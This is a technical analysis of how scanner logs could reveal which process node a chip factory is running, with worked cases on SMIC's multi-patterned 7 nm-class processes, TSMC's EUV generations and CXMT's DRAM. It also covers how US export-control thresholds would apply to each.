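How often a factory has to do this depends strongly on the node. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* describes single exposure as the standard for mature nodes. Graphien reports double patterning at 14 nm and three or four passes for a few critical layers at 7 nm, which was the most anyone had attempted with immersion.

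| Process | Exposures for a critical layer | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Usually one | One reticle per layer, apart from rework |
| 14 nm | Two | Pairs of reticles on the finest layers |
| 7 nm-class without EUV | Three or four | Groups of reticles on a handful of layers, pairs on others |

Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president, told eeNews Europe in *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* that some 7 nm layers would take as many as 13 passes without EUV. Graphien's figure is much lower, but ASML was trying to sell EUV at the time.

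Tom's Hardware also gives a figure of up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm, which seems to have a similar origin. The forum thread *[ASML] Intel to introduce EUV in 2016* quotes a press report in which van den Brink predicted 34 immersion steps for a 7 nm chip, against nine with EUV. The figure was therefore a forecast, not a count from a real process. It still fits Fedasiuk and Torres's account, since about a dozen critical layers needing two to four exposures each would take 24 to 48 in all.

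The total number of exposures per wafer is less useful than the number per layer for identifying a process node, because the total also depends on how much wiring the product needs. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on a comparable process. The budget chip had fewer layers of wiring, and its pitch had widened to 850 nm by metal layer M9, whereas the Kirin kept fine pitches up to M11. A large difference in the total would still suggest a different node. Semiconductor Engineering puts a typical device at 50 or more mask levels, compared with more than 80 lithography steps for 7 nm logic. But a difference of ten exposures could come from the chip's design.

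Repeated exposures are better evidence than any one recipe because old processes rarely produce them. Finding four reticles on one layer in every lot should change an inspector's mind much more than finding a line pattern at 128 nm, which is about as likely on a 28 nm wafer as on a 7 nm-class one. A second reticle does have a few innocent explanations. For example, if a chip is larger than the exposure field, the factory has to print it in pieces. But those exposures fall side by side, and the inspector would see this in the log's field positions.

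The mask count identifies a class of process but not an exact pitch. SMIC's patent application uses five masks for a 24 nm pitch, and TSMC's example also uses five, for a pitch that the SemiWiki analysis calculates as 35 nm.

### How overlay shows up in the log

Graphien lists three remedies for poor overlay: using one machine for the critical layers, extra alignment, and rework. Each would leave traces in the log. Lithographers call the error between two layers printed on the same scanner "single-machine overlay" and the larger error between layers printed on different scanners in a matched set "matched-machine overlay".

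Factories normally accept the larger error because they want to send each lot to whichever machine is free. They can reduce it somewhat by limiting the run paths, which are the combinations of machines a wafer may pass through. Graphien suggested that a Chinese factory could go further and dedicate one machine to all of a wafer's critical layers. Immersion scanners are available more than 97 percent of the time and ASML's engineers arrive within hours of a serious failure, which weakens the usual objection that a single breakdown would hold up production.

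An inspector could easily tell from the combined logs whether a factory keeps each lot on one scanner for its critical exposures. If a factory has five matched scanners and picks one at random for each exposure, the chance that a lot's four critical exposures all happen on the same scanner is 1 in 125. Among thousands of lots, this would happen to some by chance. If it happens to nearly all of them, the factory must have a rule.

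The rule may extend to the wafer table, or chuck, since each scanner has two and they differ slightly. ASML's best overlay figures are for a dedicated chuck. Raaijmakers (2021) reports that the NXT:2050i has a 1 nm overlay specification and achieved 0.7 to 0.8 nm in tests on twelve wafers, whereas the NXT:1950i platform of 2010 started at 3 nm. Overlay is worse in production than on test wafers, at 2 to 2.5 nm for leading chipmakers, according to an ASML researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering.

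Extra alignment is the next sign to look for. The NXT:2000i could measure 28 alignment marks per wafer while processing 275 wafers an hour, and the NXT:2050i can measure 55 at 295 an hour, so the number of marks partly reflects the age of the machine. A better clue is whether the factory gave up speed to measure more marks. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, aligning a wafer generally must not take longer than exposing the one before it, which leaves about 13 seconds at 275 wafers an hour. Beyond that, each additional mark slows the scanner down, and the slowdown would be visible in the timestamps. Graphien mentions this combination of a slower scanner and more alignment measurements as a way to make multi-patterning work at 7 nm.

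Rework gives the best overlay of all, but if 30 percent of exposures went to rework, a factory would need about 30 percent more scanners. A layer may be reworked often because its tolerance is very tight or just because its process is badly tuned, so frequent rework is weaker evidence of a tight tolerance than tool dedication is.

All of these practices are also used outside advanced logic. Makers of multi-patterned memory, for example, expose successive layers on the same scanner. Some factories can now run advanced processes without these practices by using what Graphien calls self-aligned integration, a series of extra process steps that makes tight overlay control unnecessary.

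### Predicting overlay without measuring it

The best overlay evidence of a node would be the tolerance, the largest overlay error the factory accepts on each layer. The scanner logs the positions of the alignment marks and the corrections it applied, but the tolerances used to pass or fail a lot are normally kept in the factory's process-control software.

van Garderen (2018), in *Active Learning for overlay prediction in semi-conductor manufacturing*, tested how much of the overlay one can reconstruct from scanner data. This was a master's thesis at TU Delft, with ASML's support. The data covered just over a thousand wafers from three weeks of production on four scanners, with about two thousand overlay measurements. Even with this access, van Garderen did not know how the factory controlled its overlay, because the policy was a company secret.

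The thesis broke overlay down into ten parameters, such as the shift, rotation and expansion of the whole wafer and the rotation and magnification of each field. The inputs were about 300 features from alignment, exposure and past corrections, plus the IDs of the scanner, chuck and reticle. Partial least squares regression condensed these inputs into at most 50 combinations and used them to predict each parameter. Van Garderen split the data randomly into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

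The model explained 73 percent of the variance in one component of wafer rotation and 68 percent in one component of wafer expansion, but only 23 percent in a sideways shift. It explained about a third of the variance in the field parameters. The scanner's ID was an important input, which fits Graphien's point that the choice of machine matters.

An inspector with only scanner logs would do worse, because the model learned from real overlay measurements, which the logs don't contain. The random division also let the model train on wafers that came after the ones in the test, which van Garderen acknowledges is less realistic than dividing them chronologically. More fundamentally, the scores measure how well the model predicts variation from wafer to wafer, so even with a perfect score, the inspector would not know whether the factory's limit was 3 nm or 8 nm.

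Better data may exist, but the factory may not be able to provide it. *Computational overlay metrology with adaptive data analytics* puts the data output of a scanner and its light source at more than 700 GB a day, from over 20,000 sensors. @lithos_graphein writes that the machines generate data that even the factories running them can't see. An inspector would presumably need ASML's help to get it, and that help may become harder to obtain. The MATCH Act, which was part of the US Senate's defence bill in November 2026, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate's version would also ban servicing them.

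### N+2, N+3 and their successors

N+3 shows how little an inspector can learn from a node's name. Before anyone had measured the Kirin 9030, observers argued for months about whether it was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, but still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6.

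In scanner records, N+3 should differ from N+2 most visibly at M0, where the switch to quadruple patterning changes the printed pitch by more than half and adds masks. Most of the other dimensions changed only a little. From N+2 to N+3, the gate pitch went from about 63 to 57 nm and the M2 pitch from about 42 to 40 nm, while M3 stayed at 44 nm. For M2, the best sigma would rise from 0.85 to 0.89, which an inspector could easily miss.

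The comparison would be far more reliable with a reference. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* provides one for N+3. It reconstructs the complete set of lithography masks, including the patterning technology for each layer, from the chip in a phone that anyone can buy. An inspector could check a factory's exposure log against this reference from the fins to the top wiring. The test is demanding because dozens of exposures would have to match in the right order.

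Such references may soon be useful outside SMIC. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong, at the government's direction. A second factory would probably have a different mix of scanners and might use different resists, so its doses and some of its pupils would differ, but the sequence of masks should change much less.

They also sketch a possible N+4 process with a density close to that of TSMC's 5 nm node. M2 would shrink to about 35 nm and need quadruple patterning. M1 could also shrink, to 36 nm, and need quadruple patterning, or SMIC could change the layout and relax M1 to 54 nm. With the relaxed layout, M1 would be easier to print on the more advanced process, so an inspector shouldn't expect every layer to get harder to print from one node to the next.

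### The wafer bridge

All of this depends on having the wafer's whole history. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two neighbouring SMIC factories joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One makes advanced logic and is on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. The other officially runs only older processes, and it can import many more tools. Patel and colleagues argue that the two form one continuous factory for production purposes.

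They consider it obvious that the factories share equipment. This is plausible because SMIC would gain so much from sharing, but it is an inference from the track and the incentives. The track alone doesn't show which wafers cross it.

If wafers move between the factories, each factory holds only part of their record. Suppose a 7 nm-class lot gets its multi-patterned layers in one factory and its single-patterned layers in the other. An inspector with access only to the second factory would find one reticle per layer, moderate settings and no special care over overlay, all consistent with a declared 28 nm process. Joining that factory's logs by lot ID would not help, because the missing exposures are recorded only at the first factory.

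The alignment data might reveal the gap. If the log shows a scanner measuring marks that no machine in the building printed, the wafer must have been exposed somewhere else. A lot that first appears in the log with several layers already on it would raise the same suspicion. Such evidence would prove that exposures are missing, but the inspector still wouldn't know how many there were or how fine their patterns were.

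Patel and colleagues point out that a company can also have scanners delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any factory, restricted or not. An inspector would therefore do better to request records for every scanner by serial number, wherever it is now, and to treat the buildings at both ends of a wafer bridge as one site.

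## TSMC's EUV processes: layer counts, dose and adjacent nodes

TSMC first made chips with EUV in 2019, on its N7+ process, for Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon. TSMC owned 42 percent of the world's EUV machines that year and now owns more than half (Shilov 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*). An inspector has to work through SMIC's logs layer by layer, but could start on TSMC's by counting the EUV exposures each wafer received. That count separates several of TSMC's generations but is much less useful for telling apart the variants within one generation.

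### EUV exposures per wafer

TSMC publishes few process dimensions. SemiWiki's review of TSMC's two 3 nm papers criticizes them because one gives only a gate pitch and the other only a minimum metal pitch. Most other figures come from analysts, who measure finished chips and estimate the number of masks.

| Process | EUV exposures | Gate pitch | Finest metal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | None (official) | 57 nm (analyst) | 40 nm (analyst) |
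| N7+ | About 5 (analyst) | No figure | No figure |
| N5 | Over 10 (official), about 14 (analyst) | 51 nm (analyst) | 28 nm (analyst) |
| N3B | About 25 (analyst) | 45 nm (official) | No figure |
| N3E | About 19 (analyst) | 48 nm (analyst) | 23 nm (official) |
| N2 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The analysts' exposure counts come from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). It lists 25 exposures for N3B, the first 3 nm process, nearly 80 percent more than for N5, which implies 14 for N5. It also lists three times as many exposures for N5 as for N7+, which implies about five for N7+. The official N5 figure comes from a 2019 TSMC paper, as reported by the design-software company Cadence.

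The N7 and N5 dimensions are from Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, which measured N5 in electron microscope images of an Apple A15. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* puts N3's gate pitch 6 nm below N5's, which agrees with the measured 51 nm for N5 and the official 45 nm for N3.

Analysts usually call these counts "layers", but they seem to be counting exposures. TSMC said that N3E needs only one exposure on three critical layers that previously needed double patterning. WikiChip Fuse interprets this as removing six exposures, counting both the lines and the vias (the vertical connections between wiring layers), which leaves 19 exposures for N3E.

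The estimate of 25 appears in several places, but these sources may not be independent. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* credits it to SemiAnalysis and the investment bank China Renaissance. An inspector would be comparing an exact count from the log with a rough estimate.

### Which processes the count can separate

N7 and N5 are easy to tell apart, because N7 production wafers get no EUV exposures and N5 wafers get more than ten. The total number of exposures is a worse guide, because each EUV exposure replaces several immersion ones. Cadence estimates that N5 needs about 75 masks and would have needed over 100 without EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres counted more than 80 lithography steps for 7 nm logic, so N5 may well need fewer exposures than N7.

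TSMC gives N6 design rules compatible with those of N7 so that customers can easily move their N7 designs to it, but N6 uses EUV for a few layers and N7 uses none. The scanner log would clearly separate the two, although someone measuring the finished chips might struggle to do so. N6 and N7+ would be harder to separate by counting EUV exposures, since both have only a handful.

Processes within the 5 nm family are much harder to tell apart. The family includes several processes with "4" in their names, such as N4P and N4C, which AnandTech describes as 5 nm-class. Angstronomics notes that variants don't normally change the critical dimensions, apart from a slightly relaxed gate pitch. TSMC might still remove a mask or move a layer from immersion to EUV. An inspector with references for both processes could notice such a change, but a difference of one or two masks could also be due to the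 product.

The name "3 nm" covers two quite different processes, N3B and N3E. They follow different design rules, and WikiChip Fuse treats them as separate lineages. If its estimates are right, they differ by six EUV exposures. Wiring differences between products probably couldn't hide a gap that large, because the layers that vary most are the coarse upper ones, which don't need EUV. N3P and N3X came later in the family, and AnandTech says that N3P improves performance and density while N3X tolerates higher voltages. Neither change requires a different number of exposures, so an inspector should probably report "N3E or a derivative".

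It is unclear how well the EUV layer count would separate N2 from the 3 nm family. WikiChip Fuse expected only a modest increase in EUV layers at N2. LaPedus also quotes TSMC's Geoffrey Yeap saying that one metal layer now takes a single EUV exposure and one etch, which eliminates multiple EUV masks. N2's total could therefore be close to that of N3B or N3E.

The early layers may help more in identifying N2. It replaces fins with nanosheets, which are stacked ribbons of silicon whose width the designer can vary, so the uniform grid of fins near the start of the wafer's history should disappear. N2P would be no easier to separate from N2 than N4P is from N5. TSMC says N2P keeps the same design rules as N2 and expects it could account for most use of the node.

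### Reading the pitch from an EUV pupil

The sigma relation from the SMIC case also applies to EUV. At a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, it becomes σ = 20.5 / p, where p is the pitch in nanometres. The best sigma is 0.57 for a pitch of 36 nm and 0.68 for 30 nm, a difference that should be easy to see in a pupil map. For N5, the best sigma would be 0.58 for the second metal layer, which has a pitch of 35 nm, and 0.73 for the finest wires, at 28 nm.

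The inspector has to know the wavelength before inferring pitch from sigma, because a sigma of about 0.57 means a pitch of 36 nm on an EUV scanner and about 125 nm on an immersion scanner.

Multi-patterning causes the same problem here as at SMIC. N3E's finest metal pitch is 23 nm, below a low-NA EUV scanner's practical limit of about 26 nm. If TSMC splits those wires evenly between two exposures, each exposure prints a 46 nm pitch and the best sigma falls to 0.44, which is lower than the sigma for N5's finest wires even though N3E is the newer process.

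Some layers also mix pitches. A SemiWiki forum analysis of N5 suggests that one layer may contain pitches from 28 to 40 nm. Illumination that suits the finer lines reduces the depth of focus for the coarser ones, so TSMC probably uses more than one exposure, according to the analysis. If TSMC instead used a single exposure with a compromise pupil, the inspector could not reliably infer the pitch from the pupil.

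The pupil may be more useful for identifying the process. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) describes the software model that converts a chip design into shapes on a mask. Engineers calibrate it for a particular pupil, resist and etch process. A new pupil requires a new calibration, so a foundry with hundreds of customers has a strong reason to use the same pupil for all of them. If the pupils on a dozen EUV layers matched those of a known N5 wafer, that would be strong evidence of the N5 family, even if the inspector couldn't work out a single pitch.

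### What sets the dose

Finer features need more light if all other conditions are the same, though in a factory they rarely are. *Lithographic performance of ZEP520A and mr-PosEBR resists* (2017) compared lines at half-pitches of 50, 25 and 22 nm in two resists. The dose needed to print lines and spaces of equal width rose as the pitch shrank.

The resist has a threshold, which is the dose at which it starts to clear or harden. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team at ASML, use a simple relation in *A study of patterning 36nm-pitch logic contact holes in a metal oxide resist*:

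printing dose = resist threshold / relative brightness at the feature's edge

The fitted threshold is 10 mJ/cm² for a conventional, chemically amplified resist and 16.5 mJ/cm² for a metal-oxide resist. The brightness at the edge of a hole depends on the mask and the pupil. If the edge gets only an eighth of the full brightness, the conventional resist needs a dose of 80 mJ/cm².

Random noise limits how far a factory can reduce the dose. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) gives the energy of an EUV photon as 92 eV, about 14 times that of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 4,000 EUV photons fall on a square 14 nm wide, compared with 57,000 at 193 nm.

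The resist absorbs only some of the photons. SemiWiki gives absorption coefficients of 5 per micrometre for conventional resist and 20 for metal-oxide resist, so a film 30 nm thick would absorb about 14 or 45 percent. The random variation in a count of N photons is about √N, which is 4.2 percent of the photons absorbed in the conventional film and 2.4 percent in the metal-oxide one. Halving either percentage takes four times the dose.

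Too much variation causes ragged lines or missing holes, and holes are especially vulnerable because they are so small. Tseng and colleagues required that 20 nm holes vary by no more than 2 nm. In their simulations, meeting that limit at a pitch of 36 nm required a dose of about 80 mJ/cm². They then adjusted the size of the mask openings so that holes at every spacing would print correctly at that dose. The dose in such a recipe depends mostly on how much variation the factory will accept.

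EUV sources produce relatively few photons, so a higher dose means a slower scan, which gives factories a reason to keep the dose low. Patel and Koch write that even small improvements in a resist's sensitivity can have a big effect on output. Xu and Gillijns (2022) study how to lower the dose by changing the mask, and warn that low doses typically make line widths less uniform. Two factories could balance throughput and uniformity differently for the same pattern.

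Immersion layers typically need a dose of about 10 to 50 mJ/cm². Published EUV doses range from about 30 to 80 mJ/cm², so the two ranges overlap. The table below compares some EUV results. The dose for 24 nm lines is a minimum that Silicon Semiconductor reported from imec. Chen (2021), in *SPIE 2021 (virtual) Advanced Lithography conference*, took the dose for 40 nm holes from ASML's papers.

| Pattern | Pitch | Dose |
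|---|---|---|
| Lines, one exposure | 24 nm | 34 mJ/cm² |
| Holes, two exposures of lines | 28 nm | 45 mJ/cm² combined |
| Holes, one exposure | 36 nm | About 80 mJ/cm² (simulated) |
| Holes, one exposure | 40 nm | 80 mJ/cm² |

An inspector who assumed that a higher dose meant a finer pitch would put these patterns in almost exactly the wrong order.

### imec's two ways to print the same holes

The 28 nm holes come from an experiment that held the pitch constant. In *Tomorrow's pitches on today's 0.33 NA scanner*, Franke, Davydova and colleagues (2021) used an ASML NXE:3400B to print contact holes in a metal-oxide resist by two methods.

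One method exposes the holes directly through a single mask. The other exposes a set of parallel lines and then a second set at right angles to it, in the same resist. The resist is negative-tone, so light hardens it and the developer washes away whatever stayed dark. Only the small squares where the dark lines of the two sets cross stay dark through both exposures, and these become the holes. Lines are easier to image sharply than holes because each set can have its own dipole illumination.

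The single exposure and the pair of line exposures both worked, but at very different doses. Imec's 2021 announcement, *Imec Pushes Single-Exposure Patterning Capability of 0.33NA EUVL to its Extreme Limits*, gives a combined dose of 45 mJ/cm² for the two line exposures. The single exposure probably needed considerably more. *Ultimate 2D resolution printing with negative tone development* had earlier compared the same two approaches and found that one exposure could match the result of two, "at admittedly high dose".

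In a scanner log, the direct method would appear as one reticle at a high dose. The other method would appear as two reticles at perhaps 22 mJ/cm² each, with dipoles turned 90 degrees from each other. The holes, the resist and the type of machine would be the same for both methods. The inspector would have to add the two doses in the second method. Adding them would be wrong for ordinary double patterning, where the factory etches the wafer and applies fresh resist between exposures. The timestamps should distinguish these two cases, because a trip to the etching machine takes much longer than a change of reticle.

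In the experiment, the light filled as little as 6 percent of the pupil, and only about 35 percent of the light reached the reticle. Chen reports a smaller loss for 28 nm lines, where the best illumination used half the source's power. At a given dose and source power, losing half the light doubles the exposure time. An inspector could therefore look for unusually slow exposures as a sign of a narrow pupil, even if the log doesn't include the pupil map.

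### How much the dose adds

If an inspector already knows the wavelength, layer and resist, the dose gives some information about pitch, because the biggest confounders are known. But the dose also depends on the mask, the tolerance for random variation and how the wafer is treated outside the scanner.

Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction* (2026) reports that raising the oxygen level from 21 to 50 percent during the bake after exposure made metal-oxide resists respond 15 to 20 percent faster. A factory could cut its dose accordingly without changing the pitch, the mask or the resist. The gate pitch differs by only 6 percent between N5 and N3E, so a change in the bake could easily hide any difference in dose due to pitch.

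The dose therefore adds very little once the wavelength, the number of EUV layers and the pupils have been used to identify the process. It is more useful for comparing lots within one factory, because a well-run EUV scanner can hold its dose to within about half a percent from day to day. If two lots have nearly the same dose on each of 14 EUV layers, they very likely went through the same process, whatever the reason for each value.

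Even this comparison goes out of date. Since 2019, TSMC has doubled the number of wafers each EUV machine processes per day, which Shilov reports it did by optimising the dose and the resist. The doses in a 2020 reference log for N5 might not match those on an N5 wafer today, although the number of exposures should still roughly match.

### The products on each node

TSMC sells the same processes to companies that make very different chips. The table gives some examples for each family.

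| Family | AI accelerators | Phone and computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 | Qualcomm Snapdragon 855 |
| 5 nm | Nvidia H100 and Blackwell | Apple A15 and M2, Huawei Kirin 9000 |
| 3 nm | AMD MI355X, Amazon Trainium3 | Apple A17 Pro and M4 |
| 2 nm | AMD MI455X | AMD Venice server processors, Apple phone and PC chips |

The 2 nm products are the newest. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* listed AMD's Venice and Apple's processors among the chips planned for N2. So far, phones and PCs have been the first to get 2 nm-class chips. TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026) notes that the industry's first such products weren't AI data-centre chips. If an inspector had found a 2 nm wafer early in production, a phone or PC chip would have been a better guess than an accelerator, but only because of the market at the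 time.

The density of a chip's circuit blocks might seem to help identify its product type. Angstronomics describes two sets of standard circuit blocks for N5. The dense set has a gate pitch of 51 nm and a second-metal-layer pitch of 35 nm, while the high-performance set has wider pitches of 57 and 40 nm. Apple's A14 phone processor averages 134 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the density of the dense set, and Nvidia's H100 averages about 92 million, close to that of the high-performance set.

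The best sigma for the second metal layer would be 0.58 with the dense set and 0.51 with the high-performance set. But if TSMC uses one pupil for all its customers, this difference wouldn't appear in the log. Some chips also use both sets. The Snapdragon 855 has high-performance blocks in its fastest core and dense ones elsewhere.

An accelerator can also contain dies from more than one node. AMD's MI300X stacks N5 compute dies on top of N6 dies that handle memory and communication. An inspector who correctly identified a wafer as N6 could therefore be wrong to conclude that it was too old for a modern AI accelerator.

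## CXMT's memory chips and the 18 nm export threshold

An AI accelerator sits idle when its memory can't supply data fast enough, so US export rules cover memory chips as well as processors. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the leading Chinese maker of DRAM. Its advanced process was so close to the legal limit of 18 nm half-pitch that a change in the calculation method apparently moved it across the limit.

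An inspector with CXMT's scanner records could probably tell that a wafer carried DRAM. Determining whether the DRAM met the 18 nm export threshold would be much harder, because the records give only rough pitches and a difference of a nanometre or two can change the result.

### Which chips count as advanced

The October 2022 export rules set limits for three kinds of chip. Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce*, lists these limits as 14 nm or less for logic chips with fin transistors, 18 nm or less for DRAM, and 128 layers or more for NAND flash storage.

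Companies found these limits hard to apply. One told the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, and another that the rules didn't explain how to calculate a DRAM chip's half-pitch. BIS agreed with both. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added a definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits". Logic chips qualify if their transistors are not flat or if their node is 16/14 nm or less, as shown in a figure in the 2016 IRDS roadmap. NAND still qualifies at 128 layers. For DRAM, BIS kept the 18 nm limit and adopted an IRDS formula for calculating half-pitch.

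The definition applies to whole buildings. A supplier needs a licence to send any item covered by US export law for chip production in a Chinese building that makes advanced-node chips, even if most of the building's output is older. An inspector would therefore need to find only one advanced product. If the supplier doesn't know whether the building makes such chips, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment and materials, so even an inconclusive finding would have legal consequences.

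A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) also covers connected buildings like SMIC's. If one building makes advanced-node chips, suppliers must treat both as a single facility unless they can show that the other does not.

### Calculating the half-pitch

A DRAM cell stores one bit and sits where two wires cross. The word line selects a row of cells and the bit line carries the data. The area of the cell is the pitch of the word lines multiplied by the pitch of the bit lines, and the 2023 formula converts this area into a half-pitch:

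half-pitch = √(cell area / cell size factor)

The cell size factor is 8, 6 or 4, depending on the cell's layout. An ideal cell with a factor of 6 measures two half-pitches by three. At a half-pitch of 18 nm, its area is 36 nm × 54 nm = 1,944 nm², or 0.00194 µm².

Real cells don't have to keep these proportions. A hypothetical cell with a word-line pitch of 36 nm and a bit-line pitch of 62 nm has a half-pitch of 18 nm measured across the word lines. But its area is 2,232 nm², so the formula gives √(2,232 / 6) = 19.3 nm. The table applies each version of the DRAM test to this cell.

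| Rule | Test for DRAM | Result for the invented cell |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less, no method given | Advanced, if measured across the word lines |
| October 2023 | Calculated half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Not advanced (19.3 nm) |
| December 2024 | Cell area under 0.0019 µm², or density over 0.288 Gb/mm² | Not advanced by area (0.0022 µm²) |
| January 2025 | Cell area under 0.0026 µm², density over 0.20 Gb/mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die | Advanced |

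According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT's advanced DRAM had a half-pitch of 18 nm and came under the 2022 controls. The 2023 formula put the same process just above the limit, so the controls no longer covered it. CXMT also renamed the node, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

Patel and colleagues find the change suspiciously convenient. They point to lobbying by equipment makers such as Applied Materials, which had made more than $3 billion from CXMT, but they don't show that the lobbying shaped the formula. The agency had an ordinary reason to publish a formula, since companies had asked how to do the calculation. SemiAnalysis, which published the account, is a harsh critic of CXMT. Its chip conference report, *Intel GenAI for Yield, TSMC CFET*, accused the company of openly flaunting violations of export controls.

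The technical part of the account is more convincing, because the agency later conceded much the same point. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it said that the IRDS definition rested on a theoretical model and missed some real DRAM equivalent to 18 nm. It raised the area limit to 0.0026 µm² and said that this would extend the controls to DRAM factories they had not covered before. It didn't name CXMT in that explanation. (The new limit is also almost exactly what the formula gives for 18 nm with a cell size factor of 8, although the agency says it based the figure on production data.)

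By the 2023 formula, the new node name of "19 nm" may even have been accurate.

### From half-pitch to area, density and vias

The agency had already dropped the half-pitch criterion in December 2024 because a factory could fit more memory on a chip without reducing the half-pitch, for example by using a more compact cell. A cell with an area of 4 times the square of the half-pitch takes up 1,444 nm² at a half-pitch of 19 nm, about a quarter less than the standard cell at 18 nm. The 2023 rule would have covered only the larger cell. The concern was realistic, since Choe (2025), an analyst at TechInsights, shows the industry moving to the compact layout within a few generations.

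The other way is to stack dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies joined by through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through the silicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that almost all advanced chips for AI data centres use HBM. For a stack, the rule defines density as total capacity divided by footprint. Eight dies with 0.15 Gb/mm² each would individually fall below the current limit of 0.2 Gb/mm², but a stack of them would have 1.2 Gb/mm², six times the limit.

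The same rule put a separate control on HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register uses total DRAM bandwidth in deciding how to treat licence applications for AI chips. Both measures concern the finished device's performance rather than how it was printed.

### Applying the tests to scanner records

None of the legal tests uses a quantity that a scanner records directly.

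| Legal test | What scanner records could contribute |
|---|---|
| Logic: transistors that are not flat | Good indirect evidence, from a uniform grid of lines early in the wafer's history |
| Logic: 16/14 nm or less | Indirect evidence, from pairs of reticles on the finest layers |
| NAND: 128 layers or more | Very weak evidence, because the scanner doesn't print the layers one by one |
| DRAM: cell area | Indirect evidence, from the printed pitches of the word lines and bit lines |
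| DRAM: density | A limit on die area, but not the capacity |
| DRAM: number of through-silicon vias | Perhaps whether there are any, but not how many |
| HBM: bandwidth per square millimetre | Nothing |

The DRAM area test looks the most promising, so it is worth trying on the invented cell. Double patterning on an immersion scanner cannot produce a pitch below about 38 to 40 nm. Word lines at a 36 nm pitch would therefore need quadruple patterning, and the scanner would print them at 144 nm, with a best sigma of 0.50. The factory could double-pattern the bit lines from a printed pitch of 124 nm, with a best sigma of 0.58. An inspector who knew all this could divide the printed word-line pitch by four and the printed bit-line pitch by two to recover the correct area.

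But the spots in a pupil have some width, which in the SMIC example left the pitch uncertain by about 8 percent either way. If both pitches were off by that much in the same direction, the estimated area could range from about 1,890 to 2,600 nm², which covers the whole gap between the December 2024 and January 2025 limits. If the inspector wrongly assumed double patterning for the word lines, the error would be larger, and the estimate would be twice the true area.

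DRAM also improves slowly, so small errors matter more. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that DRAM density only doubled in the past decade, or about 7 percent a year. A 16 percent error in the cell area therefore equals roughly two years of progress.

The density test requires the die's capacity, which has no effect on how the scanner prints the die. Samsung's 16 Gb phone memory, which Choe lists at 36.68 mm², has a density of 0.44 Gb/mm², more than twice the limit. An inspector who knew only the die area could calculate that a capacity above 7.3 Gb would exceed the limit, but would need a datasheet to find the actual capacity.

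An inspector could use the cell area to roughly check the density. At the January 2025 limits of 0.0026 µm² per cell and 0.20 Gb/mm², cells would cover 52 percent of the die, and at the December 2024 limits, about 55 percent. But this share varies between designs, and the inspector's figure for the cell area would already be uncertain.

It would be much easier to buy the chip and measure its cells under a microscope, as TechInsights does for the large DRAM makers. The scanner records could then show which other lots used the same reticles, so one good measurement would apply to a large part of the factory's output.

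### Telling memory from logic

An inspector has to know whether a wafer carries logic, DRAM or NAND before choosing a test. Identifying the chip type is easier than measuring a DRAM cell.

Most of a DRAM die is a regular array, and the illumination is matched to that regularity. Word lines and bit lines each suit a narrow dipole, and because the lines run at right angles, the two dipoles are 90 degrees apart. In the usual cell layout, the small islands of silicon that hold the transistors are slanted relative to both sets of lines, so they need a tilted dipole. A tilted dipole would be very unusual in logic, where nearly all fine lines run horizontally or vertically. The capacitor holes also form a regular grid, whereas contact holes in logic are scattered and need a compromise pupil.

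DRAM then typically needs only three or four layers of wiring, while the Kirin 9030 still had fine wiring at its eleventh metal layer. DRAM dies are also small. At most 23 of Samsung's 36.68 mm² dies would fit in a standard exposure field, and fewer once the factory leaves room for sawing.

NAND leaves a different pattern in scanner records. The factory deposits its memory layers in one tall stack and etches holes through all of them, so adding layers doesn't require a fine exposure for each one. At the edge of the stack, the factory cuts a staircase so that a contact can reach every layer. To make the staircase, it coats the wafer with very thick resist, exposes it once, then alternates between etching a step and trimming the resist back. When the resist runs out, it coats and exposes the wafer again.

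The log would show a series of coarse exposures with similar settings, which logic chips don't need. If each coat of photoresist lasted for eight steps, 128 layers would need 16 exposures. But factories can cut several layers at once, so an inspector couldn't rely on the number of exposures to apply the 128-layer test.

Some of the more obvious signs don't distinguish memory from logic. Graphien notes that factories used the same immersion scanner, the 1980Di, for 10 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM. NAND makers also need high-NA lenses for some layers. Graphien estimates that limiting the NA to 1.1 would leave the Chinese NAND maker YMTC with about 20 percent less capacity than its competitors. Multi-patterning is common in logic, DRAM and NAND.

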